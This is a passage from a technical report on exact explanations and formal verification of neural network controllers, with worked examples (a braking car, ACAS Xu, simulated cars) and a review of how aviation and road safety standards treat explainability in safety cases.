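An investigator with a recording of a bad run may want to know which inputs determined the whole sequence of actions. Bassan and colleagues extended sufficient-input explanations to answer this question. Take a run with states $s_1, \dots, s_k$ and actions $a_1, \dots, a_k$. An explanation is a list of feature sets $(E_1, \dots, E_k)$, one per step, such that for all states $y_1, \dots, y_k$:

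$$\bigl(y_{t+1} \text{ can follow } y_t, \ \text{and } y_t \text{ equals } s_t \text{ on } E_t, \text{ for every } t\bigr) \;\Rightarrow\; N(y_t) = a_t \text{ for every } t.$$

The condition that each state can follow the one before often makes explanations much shorter. The robot with three yes-or-no inputs turns left if there is an obstacle on the right ($x_3$), or if the target is on the left ($x_1$) and the left side is clear ($x_2$). Suppose it turns left at $(1,1,1)$ and again at $(1,0,1)$, and that $x_3$ can't change between the two steps. Taken alone, the first turn has two minimal explanations, $\{x_3\}$ and $\{x_1, x_2\}$, and the second has only $\{x_3\}$. Fixing $x_3$ in the first step also fixes it in the second, so $(\{x_3\}, \varnothing)$ explains both turns with a single input.

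Bassan and colleagues compare four ways to find such explanations:

- The one-shot method links $k$ copies of the network into one large network and explains that. Each query covers the whole run, so it can take very long.
- The independent method explains each step separately and joins the results. For the robot, it gives $(\{x_3\}, \{x_3\})$, which is sufficient but has one input too many.
- The incremental method applies greedy deletion to one step at a time, from the first step to the last. Each query needs only one copy of the network, plus the rules for which states can follow which.
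- The reversed method collects changes that would alter an action, and checks whether the earlier steps allow them. It then computes the smallest set of inputs that blocks all of these changes.

In the robot's second step, for example, changing $x_3$ to 0 would stop the left turn. The reversed method works backward from there and finds that $x_3$ can be 0 in the second step only if it was already 0 in the first. It records the two changes together, and fixing $x_3$ in the first step is enough to block both.

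The researchers state that the incremental method always returns a minimal explanation, but the robot is a counterexample. If the algorithm tries to free $x_3$ first, it keeps $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the first step and then has to keep $x_3$ in the second. Fixing only $x_3$ in the second step would have been enough for both turns, because $x_3$ must have had the same value a step earlier. The algorithm's explanation is still sufficient, but it is longer than necessary because the algorithm doesn't take later steps into account when it processes an earlier one.

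The experiments used two navigation tasks. In GridWorld, a network with eight inputs and two layers of eight units controls an agent moving around a grid. TurtleBot is a wheeled robot with nine inputs, seven of them from a laser scanner, and its network has two layers of 32 units. The researchers explained 931 GridWorld runs of up to 14 steps and 647 TurtleBot runs of up to eight steps, with a limit of three hours per step. The table gives average times and sizes for the runs that each method solved.

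| Goal | Method | GridWorld: time | Inputs | Solved | TurtleBot: time | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | One-shot | 304 s | 33 | 98% | 1,084 s | 6 | 91.2% |
| Minimal | Independent | 1 s | 34 | 99.9% | 1 s | 24 | 100% |
| Minimal | Incremental | 1 s | 18 | 99.7% | 764 s | 6 | 97.1% |
| Minimum | One-shot | 405 s | 14 | 29.8% | 2,228 s | 6 | 27.1% |
| Minimum | Independent | 4 s | 35 | 98.3% | 77 s | 17 | 100% |
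| Minimum | Incremental | 1,396 s | 7 | 17.9% | 637 s | 6 | 28.8% |
| Minimum | Reversed | 39 s | 7 | 99.7% | 267 s | 5 | 96.8% |

The independent method is fast, but it can't guarantee a minimal explanation for the whole run, and its explanations are several times longer than the reversed method's. In one eight-step GridWorld run, five of the 64 inputs were enough to force the agent's entire path. An investigator would likely learn more from those five inputs than from four hand-picked numbers from a single step.

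Bassan and colleagues also tested LIME and SHAP, letting each choose as many inputs as the reversed method had used. For single steps, LIME's choices were sufficient in 15% of GridWorld cases and 20% of TurtleBot cases, and SHAP's in 2% and 23%. For runs of two or more steps, neither method exceeded 2.1% at any length. The test is strict, because a method limited to the smallest possible number of inputs fails if it chooses one wrong input. Still, results this low suggest that nobody should read either method's rankings as explanations of a whole run.

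The networks are tiny. The explanations are exact only if the rules for which states can follow a given state are correct. For TurtleBot, the rules say that a turn rotates the robot by exactly 30 degrees and shifts each laser reading to the neighbouring sensor. For simplicity, the researchers chose runs in which every step except perhaps the last is a turn, so the robot stays in one place. An explanation that relies on these rules could fail on a real robot, because its wheels slip and its surroundings move.

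### Proofs that cover every run

An explanation of one run doesn't cover other runs, so a claim that the system never collides needs a proof that covers every run. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) divided the starting states of ACAS Xu into 198,764 small boxes. For each box, they computed a sound over-approximation of where the aircraft could be during the next second, then of the advice the networks could give, and repeated these steps for up to 20 seconds of flight. Unlike Bak and Tran, they covered every instant and used the original networks without rounding.

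After about 12 days of computation, they proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting states. The other 9.7% may be safe or unsafe, because the computed sets are over-approximations. The analysis covered only one pair of speeds, 700 and 600 ft/s, with both aircraft at the same altitude and the intruder first detected at 8,000 ft.

Clavière and colleagues present their map of proved and unproved states as an aid to explaining the system. They proved safety for only around 75% of the starting states in which the intruder approaches from the front left or front right, compared with 85% to 100% elsewhere, and they suggest that these approaches are the most critical. That is a reasonable guess, but the map shows where safety is difficult to prove, which is not necessarily where the controller is weak. The map could be more useful for their other suggestion, a monitor that switches to a more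 robust controller when an encounter starts in an unproved state.

A proof that follows the system for 20 seconds doesn't cover the twenty-first. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, point out that the safety of a cruise control must not depend on the length of the trip. Their method turns closed-loop safety into a condition on single decisions, which a verifier can then check. The braking car shows how this works. Suppose it approaches a stationary obstacle at speed $v$, brakes at $B = 5$ m/s² and decides every $T$ seconds. It can still stop in time if

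$$x > \frac{v^2}{2B}.$$

If it keeps its speed until the next decision, it travels $vT$ metres first. It may therefore do so only if

$$x - vT > \frac{v^2}{2B}.$$

While the car brakes, the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so the first inequality stays true. A car whose controller brakes whenever the second inequality fails will therefore never hit the obstacle, however long the trip lasts. The engineer only has to check that the network follows this rule in every state that satisfies the first inequality.

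With 100 decisions a second, the network's failure to brake at 20.1 m breaks the rule only at speeds between about 14.13 and 14.18 m/s. A slower car can still stop in time by braking at the next decision, and a faster one could not stop in time even if it braked at 20.1 m. With one decision a second, the dangerous range grows to between about 10 and 14.2 m/s. The check also shows the fault in the requirement, because a car that doesn't brake until 50 m breaks the rule at any speed above about 22 m/s.

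Teuber and colleagues call such a rule a control envelope. They took one that earlier work had proved safe for vertical collision avoidance, where the advice is to climb or descend, and checked networks with 270 hidden units against it. Each previous advisory has its own network. Two of the eight networks they analysed always satisfied the rule, and each proof took less than half an hour. The other six each violated it in 5,259 to 49,428 regions of the input space. In one example, the advice changed from climb to descend, which led to a collision six seconds later. The two proofs assume that the intruder flies level, and they don't cover advice that there is no conflict.

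The inequalities contain terms such as $v^2$, which most network verifiers can't handle. The researchers therefore replaced them with linear approximations and checked each apparent violation against the exact inequality. One of the two safe networks would have failed verification without that check. They also analysed an airship controller that did very well on average in wind, and proved that unlikely gusts could make it fail in large parts of its input space.

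### Dependence on the physical model

All of these results rely on equations for how the machine moves. Evans and Armellin (2026), in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, insert a neural network controller into the spacecraft's equations of motion. They then approximate the outcome of the whole flight by a polynomial in the starting position. Wherever the polynomial seems too inaccurate, the algorithm splits the set of starting positions and fits a new polynomial to each part. Bounds on these polynomials give bounds on the outcomes for every starting position.

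For a rendezvous in orbit, the method assessed 92.2% of the starting positions as safe, meaning that the spacecraft would get close enough to its target at a low enough relative speed. For a flight from Earth to Mars, large areas failed. In some directions, even a tiny deviation from the planned start put the spacecraft in an area where the method could not rule out arriving too fast. Evans and Armellin conclude that one could call this controller inadequate.

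The method needs smooth networks, so it doesn't apply to ReLU networks. It also doesn't give a proof, because the researchers estimate the polynomial's error by extrapolating from the sizes of its terms. The Mars assessment relies partly on sampling, since they derived the limit on arrival speed from 10,000 sampled trajectories. A safety case could use such a map as strong evidence about the modelled flight, but it would need separate evidence that the thrusters and navigation behave as the equations assume.

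In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved a control envelope safe for a car that follows another on a single lane, for trips of any length and with braking power that may vary. They then wanted to check networks trained in a simulator, but the simulator's default setting did not match its written specification. In the specification, the "brake" action slows the car down, but in the default setting it only lowered a target speed by 5 m/s. A car at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15 m/s. The proof did not apply to that car, so they changed the setting and trained new networks.

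The first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 simulations when the car in front made an emergency stop, probably because cars in the simulator rarely braked hard during training. With a monitor that overrides any action outside the envelope, it had no crashes in 1,000 runs. A second network, trained with frequent emergency stops, had no crashes in 1,000 simulations even without a monitor. Verification still found 11,059 regions where it broke the rule. Simulations started from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 when the front car braked hard.

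In 221 of these cases, the car crashed even if it made an emergency stop, although the proof had ruled this out. Prebet and colleagues traced the contradiction to the simulator, which computes motion in short time steps. With shorter steps, the crashes during emergency stops disappeared, while almost all of the crashes caused by the network remained. They acknowledge that they had treated their model as correct and the simulator as wrong throughout, and that in practice either could be wrong. Only measurements of a real car could show whether the model or the simulator describes it better.

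## What safety standards ask explanations to show

The researchers who checked ACAS Xu and the simulated cars chose what to prove. A company that needs approval has less freedom because standards and regulators determine part of what its safety case must contain. Several of them now call for explanations, but none appears to require an exact one.

### Which texts exist and whom they bind

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the field and found no released standard that dealt specifically with certifying machine learning. The road industry now has a specification for AI, while the aviation texts are still guidance, proposals or drafts.

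| Text | Covers | Force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Machine learning in autonomous systems | Guidance from the University of York | Published in 2021 |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | Voluntary standard | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Voluntary specification | Published in 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Aviation | Regulator's guidance | Published in March 2024 |
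| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Aviation | Regulator's guidance, once final | Proposed in June 2026 |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Aviation | Specifications tied to EU law, once final | Proposed in November 2025 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Aviation | Industry standard, once final | In development in June 2026 |
| IMO code | Autonomous ships | Voluntary at first | Adoption planned for 2026 |

AMLAS has six stages, from defining the scope to monitoring the system in service. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. The braking controller's fault is an example, because the computer runs the network correctly.

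In ISO/PAS 8800, a triggering condition exposes a fault or weakness in an AI component, which produces an error that can spread through the system. For the braking controller, the trigger is a gap of about 20.1 m, the weakness is the notch in the score, and the error is the missing command. According to Priyadershi et al., anyone claiming to follow the specification must identify these errors and weaknesses in the safety analysis. An annex treats explainability as a safety-related property.

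In aviation, the most detailed text on explanations comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Its concept paper sets objectives for anyone seeking approval, though EASA describes them as a first set and not a definitive way to comply. Issue 02 of the paper does not cover reinforcement learning, models that keep learning in service, or systems that act without close human oversight. Aviation grades equipment by how serious its failure would be, and EASA said it would initially accept no machine learning at the two most serious levels, A and B.

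The proposed Issue 03 would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August and still described it as proposed in a paper for a September conference (EASA, 2026). An aircraft controller trained by reinforcement learning, as the docking network was, therefore had no final guidance to follow.

EASA is developing binding rules separately. It drafted NPA 2025-07 in response to the EU's AI Act, and the proposal addresses explainability among other subjects, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, is meant to connect this general framework to the existing rules for each part of aviation. In September, Ryan's (2026) *EASA Prepares for More AI in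 the Cockpit* reported that the agency was moving towards such domain-specific requirements.

A joint committee of SAE International, an American engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European standards body, wrote the industry's own draft standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The draft covers only supervised learning in models that do not change after deployment; the committee left reinforcement learning to a second issue of the standard. It stops at level C, as EASA's guidance does for aircraft equipment, but goes one level higher than that guidance for air traffic systems.

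The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's annual report from that month still listed ED-324 as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). According to EUROCAE, a companion report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

The docking ship would come under the International Maritime Organization, which planned to introduce a voluntary code for autonomous ships in 2026 and a mandatory one in the 2030s. Until the code became mandatory, a shipowner would have to follow it only if a national authority or an insurer required it.

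### Developers, assessors, operators and investigators

EASA distinguishes four groups who need explanations. The people who build a system, those who approve it, and those who later examine its behaviour want a detailed account of the model's inner workings. The people who operate it want explanations they can use while they work.

The concept paper says that explanations for developers and assessors should at least help to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. The applicant chooses the methods and must document them. An explanation can be global, covering the whole model, or local, covering one of its outputs.

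EASA regards confidence in the model's performance as a precondition for explainability, which it says is impractical otherwise, and does not expect explanations to replace other evidence. The concept paper also allows that it may be impossible to fully open the "black box", in which case the applicant must deal with the remaining risk in some other way.

The guidance for operators is mostly about whether a person can use the explanation. The explanation should be clear, suit the operator's expertise, and help the operator judge whether an action is appropriate. It could include the system's goal or the weight given to each factor in a decision. The docking tree provides something close to these weights by showing how much each input contributed to a thruster command. A typical linear-region explanation of the same network has 180 numbers, which would be true but would hardly meet EASA's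 aim of limiting the mental effort of reading an explanation.

The timing of an explanation also matters. If a system can lower the landing gear, the crew should know before it does so, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, however, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation. It also expects no operator explanations for a fully autonomous system, which would have no operator, but developers, assessors and investigators would still need explanations.

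For accident investigators, the concept paper mainly requires recorded data from which they can reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. On an aircraft, this data must be in memory that survives a crash. With the recorded inputs and the frozen weights, an investigator can run the network again months later and compute any of the exact explanations. A surrogate's explanation recorded at the time would add little. But the recorder must store the numbers that reached the network at full precision. If it rounds a gap of 20.12 m to 20.1 m, the rerun will still show no braking command. If it rounds the gap to 20 m, the network will appear to have braked.

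ISO has also published a specification on explainability. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025) describes it as covering ways to evaluate explanations and their role in verification. It is intended for much the same range of audiences, including developers, auditors, regulators and end users, but is not specific to safety.

### How close the texts come to demanding exactness

EASA defines explainability as the capability to provide information that is, among other things, "understandable, reliable, and relevant". One objective makes the applicant responsible for the validity of each explanation given to an operator. EASA suggests ways to meet its objectives on clarity, relevance and timing, but not this one. The explanation "the car brakes below 50 m" is invalid at 20.1 m if a valid explanation has to be true of the network, but it passes with a fidelity of 99.95% if it only has to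 be right nearly always. An applicant and an assessor could reasonably disagree about which reading applies.

The goal of supporting a claim that a network has no unintended behaviour is a stronger reason to want exact methods. However, the concept paper's examples include local approximation methods, such as LIME, and maps of the image regions that influenced an output. These can reveal unintended behaviour but cannot rule it out. EASA chose the examples with image-recognition networks in mind and expects them to change as research progresses, so it has not endorsed them for controllers.

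The concept paper is stricter about another kind of surrogate, a model trained to imitate a slow physics simulation. Two objectives require the applicant to establish how accurate the simulation is, and to identify and reduce the extra uncertainty that the imitation introduces. EASA also warns that abrupt changes in the simulation make such models harder to specify. Both objectives would be just as suitable for a decision tree that imitates a controller, but Issue 02 doesn't apply them to explanations.

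The draft from SAE International and EUROCAE puts more weight on performance, and the committee's presentation describes safety in machine learning as a matter of performance at set thresholds and accepted errors. The braking controller could pass a threshold on average performance alone, since it makes the right decision at 99.95% of gaps. But the draft is also meant to limit unintended behaviour at the system level, so it would presumably require more than good average performance.

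In its September paper, EASA says that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. Elsewhere, it suggests that authorities ask whether the validation evidence covers abnormal situations and edge cases. An applicant could answer with a proof, a search for failures or a large number of tests.

The same paper has a rule for AI-based tools that may matter for explanation software. If somebody independently checks everything a tool produces, the tool itself may not need approval. If people rely on its output unchecked in a safety-related activity, it should go through a qualification process suited to the risk. Most verifiers are not AI-based, but the reasoning applies to them too. A counterexample is easy to check independently, but a report that none exists is hard to check unless the verifier also produces a proof that a second, simpler program can check.

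### Nineteen criteria for road vehicles

Priyadershi et al., all at NVIDIA, tried to turn the road standards into a test for explanation methods. They took 19 criteria from AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262, the main standard for electrical and electronic faults in cars. Each criterion belongs to one of seven stages in a system's life. For example, one criterion for hazard identification is that the method's output contains a directed causal path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour.

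They then asked whether each method's type of output could satisfy each criterion, however well the method was carried out. SHAP fails the criterion on causal paths because it produces a ranked list of features, which does not show causal links between them. A counterfactual explanation partly meets this criterion because it shows one change and its result.

| Method | Family | Satisfies | Partly meets | Fails |
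|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | Causal | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | Causal | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | Example-based | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | Correlational | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Chain-of-causation trace | Language-based | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| GradCAM | Correlational | 2 | 3 | 14 |

A structural causal model is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with an equation for each effect. A chain-of-causation trace is a short explanation in words that the driving model produces. GradCAM highlights the parts of an image that influence a network's output.

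To compare methods at each stage, the researchers gave 2 points for a criterion satisfied and 1 for one partly met. They then computed

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{best causal score} - \text{best non-causal score}}{2 \times \text{number of criteria}}.$$

On the four criteria for hazard identification, the structural causal model scored 8 out of 8 and the best non-causal method, the counterfactual, scored 3, so the gap $\Delta$ is 5/8, or 62.5%. $\Delta$ is 50% for both data management and incident investigation. The researchers call causal methods necessary at a stage if $\Delta$ is at least 30%, and only these three stages qualify. Lowering any single score by one step would not change which stages qualify. At the other four stages, a non-causal method did at least as well as the causal ones.

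SHAP does badly at hazard identification, but *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* recommends it for that stage. The standards for British hospital software require a hazard log and a safety case but don't define what evidence of interpretability these should contain. The paper proposes adding summaries of SHAP values and rankings of important features to the hazard log. A ranking can suggest where to look for a hazard, so the proposal is compatible with the NVIDIA researchers' paper if rankings are used only for that purpose. Using a ranking to show how a hazard arises would create the mismatch that the NVIDIA researchers describe.

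Their results depend heavily on how they read "causal". They follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in distinguishing between observing that two things occur together and knowing what would happen if somebody changed one. They acknowledge that causal methods would compare less favourably under other readings of the standards. An engineer who took "causal" to mean a well-reasoned account of how a failure happens might accept evidence that fails their criteria.

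They also place SHAP among methods that only describe associations, which is debatable for a network. Kernel SHAP changes the network's inputs and records the outputs, so it intervenes on the network, though not on the road. This objection doesn't affect the point about arrows.

The researchers scored the methods themselves. They plan to have two or three outside raters repeat the scoring without seeing the original results, and have committed to downgrading any verdict the raters dispute.

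### What happened when they fitted a causal model

A causal graph can get full marks under the rubric even if its arrows are wrong. Priyadershi et al. showed how much this matters by testing three of the six methods on one of NVIDIA's driving models. They used 1,996 driving clips and disturbed the images in seven ways, at several levels of severity.

The structural causal model, the only method without a failure in the rubric, linked brightness, darkness and random noise to changes in the planned path in all ten training runs. At the chosen statistical threshold, it missed the effects of fog, motion blur, rain and a blocked sensor in every run. A looser threshold added only fog. A much simpler comparison of disturbed and undisturbed clips found an effect for all seven disturbances.

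Identifying the disturbance from signals further along in the system was harder still. The researchers were right 30.4% of the time, slightly less than the 30.8% they would have achieved by always guessing the most common answer.

SHAP was also limited because it explained a second model, trained to predict how far the path would deviate, that accounted for only about 12% of the variation. Even so, SHAP ranked the disturbance among its top five features in 52.9% of the matched cases where the path changed but the driving model's stated reason did not. In one of these matched cases, the car was approaching a stop signal at low speed when the researchers brightened the image, and the planned path shifted by 32 m. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, and the causal model identified a symptom instead of the cause.

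The researchers conclude that a correlational method can be useful for screening where the causal model is weak, as long as the safety case does not present it as the main causal evidence. A causal model fitted to recordings is also an approximate explanation and, like a surrogate, can leave out a rare effect.

### Which criteria exact explanations could meet

The rubric has no separate column for exact explanations. Because correctness does not affect the score, a provably nearest counterfactual scores the same as one found by a quick search. The scores below are this report's analysis rather than the paper's results, and they apply the rubric's rule to exact methods as a group. Other assessors might score some rows differently.

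| Criterion | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Directed chain from condition to hazard | Partly | The explanation runs from input to action, and equations of motion have to supply the rest |
| Quantified effect | Yes | A region's formula gives the exact change in the output |
| Control of confounding | Yes | An engineer can change one input and hold the others fixed |
| List of triggering conditions | Yes, for small networks | A verifier can list every region where a stated property fails |
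| Signal fast enough for use in service | Partly | Checking stored inequalities is quick, but computing a new explanation may not be |
| Detection of anomalies | Partly | A monitor can flag states outside the regions already proved safe |
| Continuously updated safety indicator | Partly | Distance to the nearest unsafe region could serve, if somebody has computed those regions |
| Location of a fault | Yes | An explanation of a whole run names the steps and inputs that fixed the actions |
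| Root cause or symptom | Partly | The network's weights cannot show why a sensor reading was wrong |
| Known or unknown trigger | Partly | Somebody has to compare the condition with the hazard log |
| Support for updating the safety case | Yes | A counterexample shows which claim is false |

The braking example shows the first row most clearly. Suppose the car travels at 12 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and decides once a second whether to brake. At a gap of 20.1 m, the exact formula gives a score below zero, so the car does not brake. A second later the gap is 8.1 m, but the car needs 14.4 m to stop, and it hits the obstacle. The network's formula establishes the first step, the decision not to brake, and the equations of motion establish the rest. Bak and Tran's backward search produces longer sequences of this kind for ACAS Xu, each ending in a collision.

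On these scores, exact methods would get 7 of the 8 points for hazard identification and 6 of the 8 for incident investigation. If they counted as non-causal, $\Delta$ would fall to 12.5% and 25%, below the 30% threshold for both stages. This comparison favors exact methods, because it pools several of them while the rubric scores each method alone. Even so, the conclusion about causal methods seems to depend partly on which alternatives the researchers included.

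Exact methods do worst on data management. Its three criteria concern whether the training data are complete and representative, and whether engineers can trace weaknesses back to requirements for the data. An exact explanation describes the finished network, not the training data. It can still help indirectly, because an engineer can use it to count how many training examples fall in each linear region. If no example has a gap between 20 and 20.2 m, the two regions with the fault contain no training data, which is a good reason to collect some there. The paper doesn't give the wording of the remaining five criteria, on safety requirements, model development and verification, so exact methods can't be scored on them.

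Most of the "yes" entries also assume that the trigger is one of the network's inputs. This is reasonable for a controller that reads distances and speeds, but the disturbances in the NVIDIA pilot, such as fog and rain, are external conditions that alter thousands of pixels. An exact statement about fog would require a mathematical description of how fog changes an image, and would be only as accurate as that description.

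## Which explanation can support which claim in a safety argument

The standards leave the choice of explanation method to the developer, so the safety case has to justify that choice. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, wrote a reusable argument for this purpose. Its top claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. Three further claims support it:

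- The method is right: it gives the type of explanation the developer needs and is faithful enough to the model.
- The context is right: the explanation reaches the right people, at the right time and in the right setting.
- The format is right: those people can understand it.

The docking tree would do well on context and format because it gives the operator readable contributions while the ship is moving. It is weaker on method because it matches the network least closely in the runs where the network fails.

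Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a DeepMind system that diagnoses retinal disease. One network turns an eye scan into a map of tissues, and a second turns the map into a diagnosis. Clinicians work in the same order, so they can follow the system's logic and inspect the map, even though nobody has explained either network. Ward and Habli call this explanation faithful by definition, because the system's structure is itself the explanation. It is faithful to the structure, but it doesn't show that the map is right for a particular scan.

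The pattern requires a suitable level of fidelity but gives no method for setting it. The level should depend on the claim. A claim about every input needs an explanation without exceptions, while a claim about typical behaviour can be supported by an explanation with some. Ward and Habli also write that global methods support assurance "by allowing reasoning about all possible future outcomes". This overstates what surrogates can support, since "brake below 50 m" is a global explanation with a fidelity of 99.95%, yet it is wrong about a gap of 20.1 m.

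### Taking patients off a ventilator

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) presents a partial safety case built around three explanation methods. The network predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a mechanical ventilator within the next hour. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long keeps the patient at risk of complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement is therefore that the prediction is timely.

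The researchers chose a convolutional network because it separated the two groups of patients best. It scored 0.923 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree. People can't read such a network directly, so the researchers explained it after training.

| Method | Finding | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, which estimate how each training example affects a prediction | Patients who had needed the tube again within 48 hours made one prediction worse | The choice of training data respects the safety requirement |
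| DeepLIFT, which scores each input by comparing the network's activity with its activity on a reference input | Sedation, oxygen level, ventilator mode and two airway pressures mattered most | The network relies on clinically valid factors |
| DiCE, which searches for counterfactuals | Each counterfactual for one patient changed at least five of the 25 inputs | The prediction is robust for that patient |

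The influence result comes from a single test patient, chosen because two versions of the network disagreed. This is thin evidence, but it only had to support a decision to leave some patients out of the training data. The DeepLIFT ranking agrees with a published checklist for weaning patients and with clinicians' opinions, and it gives ethnicity, gender and age scores near zero. But the scores are averages over the whole dataset, so they could hide a small group of patients for whom the network relies heavily on age.

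The DiCE counterfactuals show only that changing five inputs is enough to reverse the prediction. Jia and colleagues conclude from them that at least five inputs have to change, but DiCE doesn't prove that it has found the smallest change. A robustness claim requires that no change to four or fewer inputs would reverse the prediction, which a verifier could try to prove. The researchers acknowledge that one patient can't establish robustness in general, and they mark that part of the argument as unfinished.

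In the safety case, the influence result supports a claim about how the network learned, and the other two results support claims about clinical validation. Test performance is separate evidence. The researchers see no role for explanations in showing that the software is correctly built. They leave that claim and the claim about data quality undeveloped.

Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable but can't assure safety on their own. An explanation describes what a model does, but a clinician still has to judge whether that is appropriate. They accept that explanations added after training can't be completely faithful, and they name clinical trials, static analysis of the code, test coverage and formal methods as other sources of evidence. This seems right. Their best result, the DeepLIFT ranking, is persuasive mainly because doctors already had a checklist to compare it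 with.

### A safety argument for the braking car

Suppose a company wants to use the braking controller in a car limited to 20 m/s. The controller decides ten times a second, and the car brakes at 5 m/s². The top claim is that the car never hits a stationary obstacle it could have avoided by braking as soon as the controller received the gap. Five claims support it:

1. The requirement is right. The car must brake at every gap up to 42 m, and must not brake at gaps above 52 m, where a needless stop could cause a rear-end collision.
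2. The network meets this requirement at every gap from 0 to 100 m.
3. The whole car stays safe when the network controls it.
4. An operator can intervene if the controller fails.
5. Investigators can find the cause of an incident.

The 42 m is the 40 m stopping distance plus the 2 m the car can travel between decisions. The table shows what each of four kinds of evidence contributes to each claim.

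| Claim | Surrogate: "brake below 50 m" | Exact explanation at 30 m | Full region list | Verification result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right requirement | A threshold to compare with stopping distances | The same, for one region | Every threshold, for the same comparison | Nothing, because the query assumes the requirement |
| Network meets it | Right at most gaps, wrong near 20.1 m | Proof that it brakes from 20.2 to 50 m | The complete set of failures, from 20.075 to 20.125 m | One failing gap, such as 20.1 m |
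| Whole car stays safe | A loose limit on the failure rate | The controller's part of a run, while the gap stays in that range | The controller's part of any run | A proof, if the network passes and the model of the car is right |
| Operator can intervene | A quick summary that misleads near 20.1 m | A true reason for one decision | The gaps that need a safeguard | A proof that a safeguard is unnecessary, or an example of where it is needed |
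| Incident has a known cause | The wrong action, if the gap was in the faulty strip | The exact condition, if rerun for the recorded gap | The exact condition and the extent of the fault | Whether the recorded decision broke the requirement |

No explanation of the network can establish the first claim. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) makes this division explicit in AMLAS-RL, an adaptation of the AMLAS guidance. AMLAS-RL assumes that the requirements given to the learned component are correct, and the wider safety case must supply the evidence that they are. An explanation can still help someone notice a bad requirement. For example, an engineer who reads "brake below 50 m" and knows that the car may later use a motorway has good reason to object.

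The region list refutes the second claim but doesn't settle the third by itself. A car that approaches an obstacle from far away starts braking at a gap of 48 to 50 m, which leaves at least 8 m to spare. Missing one command near 20.1 m uses up only about 1 m of that. The danger comes from obstacles that appear suddenly. If one appears 20.1 m ahead of a car travelling at 14 m/s, the car needs 19.6 m to stop and could just avoid it. But because the controller misses the first command, the car travels another 1.4 m before braking and hits the obstacle at 3 m/s. A company that could prove obstacles never appear suddenly might still defend the third claim, but fixing the network would be much easier.

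The fourth claim is about people as well as the network. In this crash, the operator would have a tenth of a second to notice the missing command and brake, so a clearer explanation wouldn't help. More generally, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes a frequent mismatch between how developers deploy explanations and how people understand things and make decisions. A company would need trials with real operators to support this claim, or it could replace it with a claim about an automatic safeguard.

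The monitor that Prebet and colleagues tested on their simulated car is one such safeguard. They also tested a shield, which picks the action the network rates highest among those the safety rule allows. The shield prevented crashes just as well as the monitor and interferes less, because it can use the network's second choice when that choice is safe. Both require an exact rule for which actions are safe, but no explanation of the network.

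For the fifth claim, suppose the recorder logged a gap of 20.09 m and no braking command. Rerunning the network on that input gives a score of −6.09. The exact explanation is that the gap was between 20.075 and 20.1 m, where the score is below zero. This explains why there was no command, but not why training produced the notch. Imrie and colleagues add that the log for a reinforcement learning controller needs to cover sequences of states, since one decision may not reveal what went wrong.

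### What a repair has to prove

Suppose a verifier reports the failure at 20.1 m, and an engineer responds by lowering the threshold of the third hidden unit from 20.1 to 20.08 m. The score at 20.1 m rises from −10.1 to 5.9, so the car now brakes at that gap and passes a test there. The new region list shows what else changed.

| Gap | Score after the change | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 m | $50 - x$ | Throughout |
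| 20 to 20.08 m | $8050 - 401x$ | Stops at about 20.075 m |
| 20.08 to 20.2 m | $399x - 8014$ | Resumes at about 20.085 m |
| 20.2 to 100 m | $66 - x$ | Continues up to 66 m |

A fault about 1 cm wide remains, and the car now brakes at gaps up to 66 m, which violates the other half of the requirement. After a repair, engineers therefore have to prove the whole requirement again, including the parts that held before.

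Halving the weights that create the notch works better. They go from −400, 800 and −400 to −200, 400 and −200. The score is linear in each region, so its lowest value between 0 and 42 m must occur where a region starts or ends, or at 42 m itself:

| Gap | 0 m | 20 m | 20.1 m | 20.2 m | 42 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Score** | 50 | 30 | 9.9 | 29.8 | 8 |

All five values are positive, so the car brakes at every gap up to 42 m. From 20.2 m upwards the score is $50 - x$ again, so the car never brakes above 52 m. Checking these few numbers proves the second claim for the repaired network.

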